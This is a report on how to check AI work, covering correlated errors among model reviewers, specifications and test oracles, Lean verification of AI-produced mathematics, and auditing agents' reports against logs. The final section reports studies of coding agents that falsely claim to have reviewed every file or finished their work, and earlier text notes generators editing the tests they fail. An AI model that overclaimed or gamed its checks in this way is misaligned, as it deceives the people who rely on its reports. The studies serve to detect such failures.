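Several weaknesses limit the conclusions from this experiment. One generator produced all the work and planted the errors. The program that matched findings to planted errors could award a match for naming the right line without identifying the fault, and it counted real but unplanted errors as false alarms. It also searched for Korean keywords, although 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings in that run, which produced the 56.7% figure. That figure was also the highest for mixed pairs, whose results ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% across the runs. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files, though none of its findings mentioned them.

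Song also recalculated the comparison on public data from ReaLMistake, a test of error detection in answers by older models. The mixed pair found 0.5 points more errors than two reviews by the same model, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Checking within and across model families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger set of 37 open models on nine benchmarks with known answers, including mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, common sense and specialist science. Most of their comparisons of reviewers used 21 of them, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model solved problems and then judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families.

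They measured the benefit as "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The lax reviewer in the earlier example, which raised confidence from 80% to 86%, would have a gain of six percentage points. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a reviewer that accepts everything from a strong generator has high accuracy but a gain of zero.

If a system keeps generating answers until the reviewer accepts one, with no limit on attempts, its final accuracy will exceed the generator's by the verifier gain. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 generator-reviewer pairs and up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted and actual improvements agreed more closely as the number of attempts rose.

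Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking answers from other models in the same family, and most from checking answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were generally more accurate reviewers. But they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

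One reason may be that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a model has already caught the mistakes it can recognise, the ones left for a further check are mostly those it can't. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

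Similarity between the generator and the reviewer also seems to matter. For 12 of the models, the researchers compared the text of each generator's solutions with the reviewer's own solutions to the same problems. The more similar the solutions were, the more often the reviewer accepted wrong answers. In pairs from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. A company choosing a reviewer could run this comparison itself rather than assume that models from different developers are different.

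Verifier gain cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a reviewer has less room to improve a strong generator's answers than a weak one's. This may explain part of the contrast between self-checking and checking others, because the best models' own answers come from a strong generator, while those from other families often come from a weaker one. But this limit cannot by itself explain why the best models accept a larger share of their own wrong answers.

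Checking helped most on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where confirming an answer can be much easier than finding it. It helped less on questions of fact, because a reviewer that lacks the relevant fact cannot verify the answer. Much everyday AI work, such as a memo about a company's invoices, depends on such facts.

### Different companies, same wrong answers

Models from different families can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure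 was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random choice is a weak baseline, since well-written questions include a wrong option that both people and models are likely to choose, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers with each other, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. If that trend holds, two of today's best models may be less independent of each other than two less accurate ones.

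Different developer names can also be a misleading sign of independence. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Shared errors distort any review that uses one model's answers as the answer key. Kim and colleagues tested this using the best model from each company as a judge. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated stronger models, because it gave them no credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The overrating was especially strong for some models from the judge's own company.

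### What nine votes are worth

On a panel of several models, a majority can outvote one model's mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and a model was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

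Kohli expressed the panel's value as an effective number of votes. Let φ be the average error correlation between two judges, and suppose for simplicity that every judge has the same error variance σ² and every pair the same correlation. The average of *k* judges' errors then has variance

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as steady as the actual panel:

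n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation (φ) was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. By the same formula, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 votes and a hundred to 2.52. Adding more such judges can never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.56.

Eckhardt and Lee warned that a single correlation cannot fully describe a group of programs. The same is true of reviewers, so Kohli also measured accuracy directly. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli then estimated how often each judge made each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items, and simulated how the panel would vote if the judges made mistakes at those rates but independently of one another. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time.

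The gap is clearest where the judges agreed. All nine chose the same label on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). They were unanimous and wrong on the other 29, which would almost never happen with independent judges. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but did not all choose the same label.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar collections of language problems and on RewardBench, where the judge chooses the better of two AI answers.

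| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI, the main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing between two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

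The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks and nearly tied with it on the fourth. Panels are still useful because a company can identify the best judge only if it already has a set of right answers. On the main task, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel still protected against picking a poor one. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right on only 63.1% of items, so a company could send those cases to a person first.

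Obvious ways to improve the panel did not work. Methods that give more weight to reliable judges closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Using only the best judge from each developer left seven judges who were together worth 1.93 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The most correlated pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

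Human panels seem to do better. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three language tasks. The estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and comes from the same labels that defined the right answers.

### Ambiguous questions and newer models

There are two obvious objections to Kohli's result. First, many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge can be marked wrong for agreeing with a large minority of people, and nine models that read a pair in the same reasonable way would appear to share an error. Second, some of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

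Kohli's data allow a partial test of the first objection. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes. This is more than on the full set, so ambiguity probably explains some of the correlation, but it is still far from nine. The figure was lowest on RewardBench, whose answers do not depend on a vote among annotators. All of these tasks involve choosing among fixed options, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for open-ended work such as code review. In Song's experiment, the correlation between Claude and GPT-5.4 was somewhat lower, at about 0.31.

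The problem appears to persist in newer models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three low-cost models from that year: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It also included Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two "decision models" that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The models applied written criteria to essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and exam answers that people had already rated.

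Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges with such different designs fail on different cases. They took the 12 errors about which Jev had been most confident from each of seven sets of ratings. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, or 96.0%, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. That baseline is well above zero because it includes each judge's general habits, such as marking too harshly. For the Decider's most confident errors, the models repeated the wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%.

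Neither longer reasoning nor more expensive models changed the pattern much. With the companies' higher-priced models, the share that repeated Jev's errors was 94.8%. These were still not the companies' flagship models, so the result is not direct evidence about the strongest systems. Learner essays were an exception for the Decider. There, the language models repeated its exact errors no more often than would be expected if their errors were independent, but they were still wrong on all of those essay cases, often by a wider margin.

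Ambiguity may account for part of this too. Jev made 72 confident errors on cases with several human raters, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of them. The models may share a reasonable reading of those cases rather than a mistake. The raters were unanimous on the other ten, which are too few to settle the question.

Combining the judges did little to improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was significantly more accurate than its best member. They also simulated a system that accepts a decision model's confident verdicts and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. This often cut costs by more than half, but the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence cut-off. The confident verdicts it accepted included the errors that the other models would also have made.

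Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that some of the shared errors may have come from the written criteria. On most of the graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than the human raters did. The raters had each benchmark's own instructions, but the models used rewritten criteria that may have left out conventions the raters followed. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it does not fit the results for the Decider, which marked the learner essays about as accurately as the human raters. If the explanation is right for the others, changing the model or developer would not have removed those errors, because every reviewer would have had the same incomplete instructions.

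## What does an external specification add, and what if the specification is wrong?

Reviewers who work from the same incomplete instructions can all make the same mistake. A reviewer with no instructions is even worse off, because it can check whether the output is consistent or agrees with its own beliefs, but not whether the output is what somebody wanted. Software testers call this the oracle problem and have worked on it for decades.

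### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever determines the right result of a test. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines it for a program that engineers keep revising. If *t* is a test and *R* is a revision of the program, Oracle_R(t) is the result that *t* should have on *R*. A failed test has found a real fault only if

Fails_R(t) and Oracle_R(t) = fail

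A test is someone's attempt to write down part of the oracle, and they can get it wrong. If a test fails when it should have passed, the fault is in the test.

*Retromorphic Testing* (2023) explains that a detailed specification would ideally let a program check every result automatically. Many developers have no such document, so they write test cases by hand, which is slow and misses faults. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) lists the four categories in a survey of the problem by Barr and colleagues: specified, derived and implicit oracles, and no automated oracle. In the invoice example, the supplier contracts are a specified oracle. An earlier memo could be a derived one, but it would pass on any mistake it contained. An implicit oracle needs no document. For example, a late share above 100% is wrong under any definition.

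Sometimes nobody knows the correct result. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes tests of software that applies medical rules to data. Each rule can pass, fail, give a warning or not apply, and for a randomly generated input it was unclear which result was correct. One proposed remedy is to ask a language model, which puts the model's own answers in place of the missing standard.

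Testers also use partial oracles. In differential testing, they run two programs on the same input and investigate any disagreement. In metamorphic testing, they change the input in a way that should have a known effect. For example, shuffling the rows of the invoice export should not change the share of late payments, and moving a payment to a later date should never make a late payment count as on time. The AI's method would pass both tests because it applied the wrong definition consistently. A second program would expose the error only if it used a different definition, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed how often separately written programs share a fault.

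### What makes a specification governing

The supplier contracts can settle what "late" means because the company must pay its suppliers on those terms, whatever definition the AI uses. The AI did not write the contracts, and because they existed before the memo, nobody could have chosen the definition to suit the result. They also have dates and versions, so if a supplier renegotiated its terms in August, a reviewer can tell which terms applied to an invoice from July.

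An output sometimes shows that the specification is wrong. Someone responsible for the specification should then decide how to change it, separately from the decision about the output, and record the change as a new version. If a generator can edit the tests that its code fails, passing them is very little evidence that the code is correct.

AI can still help draft the specification. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher who argues for writing specifications before code, cites a study by Fonseca, Lima and Faria of a tool that turned written task descriptions into test scenarios for a BMW mobile app. Practitioners reported that it often saved a full developer-day per feature. Their work shifted from writing the scenarios to checking them. The person checking has to compare the scenarios with the original request, because comparing them with AI-written code would only show that two AI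 outputs agree.

People with equal authority can also disagree about what is correct. *Harden and Catch* calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has a single true oracle, because software engineering is partly a social process and engineers may have different expectations. For example, the 30 days might run from arrival under a company's contracts but from approval under its finance policy. Someone has to decide which document governs the memo, or two careful reviewers may reach opposite verdicts.

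### What each kind of specification can decide

| Specification | What it can decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Whether the output gives the expected results in the cases tested | Every other case, and whether the expected results are right |
| Formal theorem statement | Exactly what a proof must establish, in every case the statement covers | Whether the statement means what people intended |
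| Contract or regulation | Which rule applies | How a vague term applies to unusual facts |
| Scoring rubric | Which qualities count, and for how much | Whether this output has those qualities |

A single executable test would have caught the invoice error. Suppose an invoice arrived on 1 July, a manager approved it on 12 July, and the company paid it on 5 August. The payment was late under the contract because it came 35 days after the invoice arrived, but the AI would have counted 24 days from approval and classified it as on time. Anyone who had read the contract could write this test in a minute, and a computer could run it on every later version of the analysis.

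Passing tests is weaker evidence about the cases that nobody tried. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Knight and Leveson required each program to pass 200 random tests. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 13% chance of passing them all, and one that fails on 0.07%, the average in their experiment, has an 87% chance. An expert can design better tests by choosing inputs that seem likely to cause failures, but only if those guesses are right.

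A formal proof covers every case, but it needs exact requirements, and few outputs outside mathematics and some software have requirements that can be stated exactly. Contracts and regulations cover far more ordinary work, though someone has to interpret them. A rubric depends most on the reviewer's judgment. Two reviewers can use the same rubric to grade an essay's argument, but each still has to decide how well the essay makes its case.

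### Faults that are invisible without the rule

In March 2026, Zietsman ran three small experiments on what AI reviewers miss when they have no specification. Each experiment used five short Python functions, each with one planted fault. AI tools reviewed every function five times with a neutral prompt. For comparison, Zietsman ran behaviour-driven development scenarios, which describe a starting situation, an action and the required result in a form a program can check. A scenario for a website might require that, with ten items and five to a page, the second page shows items 6 to 10.

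The first experiment used five textbook faults, such as a wrong leap-year rule and an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages. Claude, the only reviewer, found all five in every run. Zietsman had expected it to miss some, so he narrowed his hypothesis to faults that break a rule a reader cannot infer from the code.

The second experiment tested such rules, again with Claude alone. The functions calculated insurance premiums, tax, interest rates, aircraft maintenance dates and share dilution. In the first run, the docstrings (short descriptions that programmers put inside functions) stated the correct rule, so Claude had a specification to compare the code with. Zietsman replaced the docstrings with neutral ones and ran the experiment again.

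Claude still found three of the faults every time, but Zietsman judged that these could be spotted from the code itself. One function, for example, divided by a fixed 365 days, which programmers recognise as a common mistake. Claude found the share-dilution fault in four runs out of five and the interest-rate fault in none. The interest-rate function interpolated linearly between known rates, whereas the bond market's convention is to interpolate their logarithms. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted but declared the method correct.

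The third experiment used four tools: Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini, and Amazon Q, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each tool found the fault.

| Function with the planted fault | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
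| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The medical rule comes from the coding guidelines for ICD-10-CM, a system of diagnosis codes. Codes V00 to Y99 record external causes and cannot be the principal diagnosis. None of the 20 reviews mentioned that the function broke this rule.

The aviation function required jets to keep 45 minutes of fuel in reserve and piston aircraft 30, but the correct figures are the reverse. The swapped version looks plausible because a larger aircraft might seem to need a larger reserve. Claude's output described the swapped figures as official in all five runs. Only Gemini detected the fault, so a majority vote among the four tools would have approved the function.

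Small leaks also changed the results here. In its first run, Gemini's tool read the specification files from the computer's disk, so Zietsman had to repeat the test in a sealed environment. Amazon Q found the gas-day fault five times out of five, but only twice after Zietsman removed an unused line of code that hinted at the answer. Anyone who tests reviewers this way needs to check everything the reviewer can see.

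### How much the experiments prove

The scenarios caught every fault in all three experiments because, as Zietsman acknowledges, whoever wrote them knew where the faults were and wrote a scenario to catch each one. A team writing specifications for real software doesn't know which mistakes the generator will make, so the perfect score does not indicate how many faults that team's scenarios would catch.

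The objection does not affect the AI reviewers' results, which would be the same if no scenarios existed. Those results show that capable models can repeatedly approve code that breaks a published rule, and can defend the wrong version. They don't show how often this happens. The 20 reviews of the medical function all concerned one fault, which Zietsman had included because it was hard to see, and two of the four tools used Anthropic models. The models did not apply the medical rule. Zietsman concludes that it was missing from every model's training data, but they might have known it and failed to recall it during a review.

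The case for a specification is stronger when the rules are unpublished. A model might learn aviation rules from public documents, as Gemini apparently did, but it cannot use them to find out when the 30-day period starts under a particular company's private contracts.

None of these experiments compared AI reviewers given a proper specification with reviewers given none, and Zietsman lists this among the studies still to do. The field evidence he cites is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when it worked from specifications written by people, but adoption doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer found. Jin and Chen found that models often misjudge whether code meets written requirements, sometimes by rejecting correct code. A prose specification therefore helps only as far as the reviewer can apply it, whereas an executable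 test gives the same verdict every time.

Some faults are beyond what a specification can practically cover. Zietsman's examples include two processes that interfere with each other only when the system is running, and a half-finished move from one software design to another. He thinks AI reviewers are best suited to structural problems like the unfinished move, though no controlled study has tested that view. He treats wrong specifications as a separate category, because a test can only confirm that the output matches the specification.

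### When the tests are wrong

Faulty tests can be common in benchmarks for AI programmers. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, each with tests to check whether a solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In July, OpenAI estimated in another audit that 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, were broken.

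The 59.4% does not apply to the whole of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI audited problems that models had failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. If none of the other 362 problems had flawed tests, the share for the full set would be about 16%. An audit of failures will also mostly miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because those tests make problems look easy. A company that investigates only the outputs its tests reject will likewise mostly miss wrongly accepted outputs, which are usually more dangerous than wrongly rejected ones. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since its own models had failed some of these problems.

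A wrong specification can do more harm than having none. Suppose the finance department turned the AI's definition of "late" into an automatic test. The test would reject every memo that counted from the invoice's arrival and pass every memo that counted from approval. The share of right outputs that pass, *s* in the odds formula, would be close to zero, and a pass would be evidence that the memo was wrong. If the company then let the AI keep revising until it passed, the AI would tend to replace right answers with wrong ones.

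Someone therefore has to check the specification against its purpose. For software, Zietsman recommends user testing and observing how people use the product. For the invoice test, a clerk could take a few payments that suppliers had complained about and see whether the test counts them as late.

### When a model writes the tests

A model that has misread a requirement will probably repeat the misreading in the expected results when it writes its own tests, so a long list of passes can look more reassuring than it should. If the AI were asked to test its invoice analysis, for example, it might well include the payment of 5 August and wrongly record "on time" as the right answer.

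Ma, Zhang and colleagues studied model-written tests in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025). According to Zietsman's summary, the errors of model-written checkers clustered tightly, while human programmers' errors varied widely. The models' tests concentrated on the kinds of failure that models produce and neglected the more varied mistakes that people make.

Tests aimed at typical model failures should still catch some of those failures in AI-written code. The result gives more reason for caution about using such tests on human work, or on code that people and models wrote together. The tests will also miss any mistake that the model does not recognise. A company can reduce this risk and keep the speed of model-written tests by having a person work out the expected results from the governing document, at least for the cases that matter most.

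### What a proof checker settles

Formal proof offers the firmest verdict a specification can support. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write a mathematical statement and its proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof against basic logical axioms. If any step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and a persuasive explanation does not affect the result.

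The kernel is software and can have faults. Lean (2026) fixed three in its September release, after adversarial testing with AI found them. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so mathematicians can check the same proof with more than one. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that these versions may not be fully independent, but to pass all of them, a false proof would still have to exploit a fault they share.

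The larger risk is that the formal statement means something different from what its readers think. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean, for example, stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative for natural numbers *a* and *b*. The proof is valid, but someone who expected ordinary subtraction would take it as proof of something false. To rule out such errors, a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof itself.

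### The Navier–Stokes proof

Checking the statement is enough to establish whether a theorem is true, but it does not show that a written paper proves the theorem correctly. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least zero whenever x is at least −1. They also gave it a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². When they asked Astra to turn the argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

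They found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model spent about 88 hours on the solution, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification. OpenAI published a paper and Lean code.

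One step in the paper limits the size of a function N⁻¹F in terms of the function F from which it is calculated. Bastounis and colleagues compared it with the closest result in the Lean code:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ up to *m* derivatives ≤ C · ‖F‖ up to *m* + 4 derivatives

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ up to *m* derivatives ≤ K · ‖F‖ up to *m* + 5 derivatives

Here ‖ ‖ stands for the largest value that a function and its derivatives reach, and C and K do not depend on F. The Lean result is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F. Elsewhere the paper and the code give different limits for a term involving pressure and reach them by different arguments.

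Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper's proof still needs ordinary peer review, because the Lean code confirms the theorem but not the written argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the code and the written proof matters most to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its steps.

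Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This limits what a fully automatic translator can guarantee across all texts, but a mathematician can still check whether a particular formal statement matches a particular theorem.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

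On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Those proofs had passed a very strict check, but when the analysis was published four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements, which served as the specification, matched the original problems.

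That review is much easier for some results than others. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. OpenAI's model therefore did not supply that definition, and a specialist can read the whole statement in a few minutes. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

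The results without a Lean proof depend on human readers, and problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

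An error in one manuscript can spread to others that build on it. The claimed answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that an error had spread and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

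Outside mathematicians have not reached an overall verdict. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a Lean proof. He expects acceptance to take time. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read cited other people's work better than before.

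Poor writing slows the review even when the mathematics is sound. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. The mathematician also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That assessment is hard to use without a formal proof or an expert's reading, because the model might have found a real gap or rejected the claim only because it was surprising.

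By late November, nobody had verified one of the most prominent results, a claimed proof by OpenAI's model of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is a major open problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who says the result has simplified his own work, though he was not sure that anyone yet understood the proof.

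A larger claim had firmer support by then. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

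## What does raw evidence add that the AI's own account cannot?

A proof checker needs only a proof and a formal statement. Most outputs also make claims about the world, such as what an article found, how many patients fell ill or whether new code is running on a company's servers. To check those claims, a reviewer has to look beyond the output. The reviewer can work from four levels of evidence, each of which exposes different errors.

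| What the reviewer examines | Errors that become visible | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's summary | Contradictions, bad arithmetic, implausible claims | Work the AI reports but never did, and anything it left out |
| The log of what it did | Skipped steps, unopened files, failed tests | Wrong or incomplete data, and a method that doesn't suit the question |
| The original source | Misquotations, missing records, misread documents | Mistakes in the source itself, and predictions that will fail |
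| The outcome in the world | Failed predictions, and repairs that did not work | The cause of the failure, and outcomes that nobody recorded |

The log is raw evidence about the AI's actions if the AI cannot edit it, but not about the invoices, patients or servers that the output describes.

### What the summary leaves out

Coding agents are AI systems that carry out long programming tasks and report what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with the logs. They gave twelve models five reviewing tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model could handle all the files for a task at once, so none had to skip any. The researchers also used a lenient test, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line that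 appeared nowhere else.

The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews (409 runs), it falsely claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. It opened every file in the other 366 runs. Even if it had claimed full coverage in all of those, such claims would have been true only 47% of the time.

The researchers had planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of them, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 77%, but their readers knew the work was unfinished.

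These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files with the evidence spread across them, because simpler tasks did not reliably produce false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 reports sampled from real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

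Many of these agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the proposed change the developer wanted to update stayed the same. Another agent reported that a repair was live and healthy, but the health check had examined the old version, which was still running. The tests and the health check were real, but neither showed that the agent's claim was true.

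An AI's admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than its claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which AI systems built and improved other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. One of the nine said all the citations from its web-research agent resolved, one round after an automated judge had found no matching citations. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with limited time should concentrate on claims of success.

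### What the log leaves out

A program can do much of the comparison between a report and a log. Yang and colleagues built one called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of the ways in which reports commonly go wrong. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked Astra to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag were unfaithful.

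The test included only claims that the log could settle, and many logs are less informative. In a separate collection of 395 claims that agents later withdrew or corrected, the records for 56 were not enough to establish the state of the work.

Anthropic includes a reviewer of this kind in Claude Science, its product for research work. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer rereads Claude's recent responses, the plan the user approved, the saved files and the record of what ran. It then checks whether Claude's claims match that record. It looks for results that Claude reported without running anything, values that differ from the file they came from, and planned steps that Claude did not complete. A few of its checks go beyond the log, such as those for citations that do not support the claim and article identifiers that lead to a different article.

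Anthropic states that the reviewer does not re-run analyses. It can flag a conclusion that does not follow from the method Claude used, but it does not judge whether the method suited the question. In the invoice case, such a reviewer could confirm that the AI had divided 40 by 1,000 and still have no reason to open the ledger. A clean review therefore usefully confirms that Claude did what it reported, but a user could easily mistake it for approval of the analysis. The documentation includes no figures on how many errors the reviewer misses.

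### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to trust records from the company they are examining. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on evidence, treats some kinds as generally more reliable than others:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
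- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies or scans, which depend on the controls over how people made and stored them.

The auditor can still use the company's own information, which carries more weight when the company has effective controls over it. But the auditor has to test either those controls or whether the information is accurate and complete. Answers from company staff alone are never enough to support a conclusion about an important item. An auditor also cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind.

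When an AI produces the output, it is in the company's position, so asking it whether it read a document is like questioning the company's staff.

| Claim | Evidence that comes through the AI | Evidence the reviewer can get directly |
|---|---|---|
| "This article supports the conclusion" | A quotation in the AI's report | The article, from the publisher's site |
| "Sales fell by 5%" | A table that the AI cleaned and filtered | A new export from the sales system, which the reviewer analyses separately |
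| "The repair is live" | A log entry recording a successful upload | The version number on the running service, and another attempt at what failed before |

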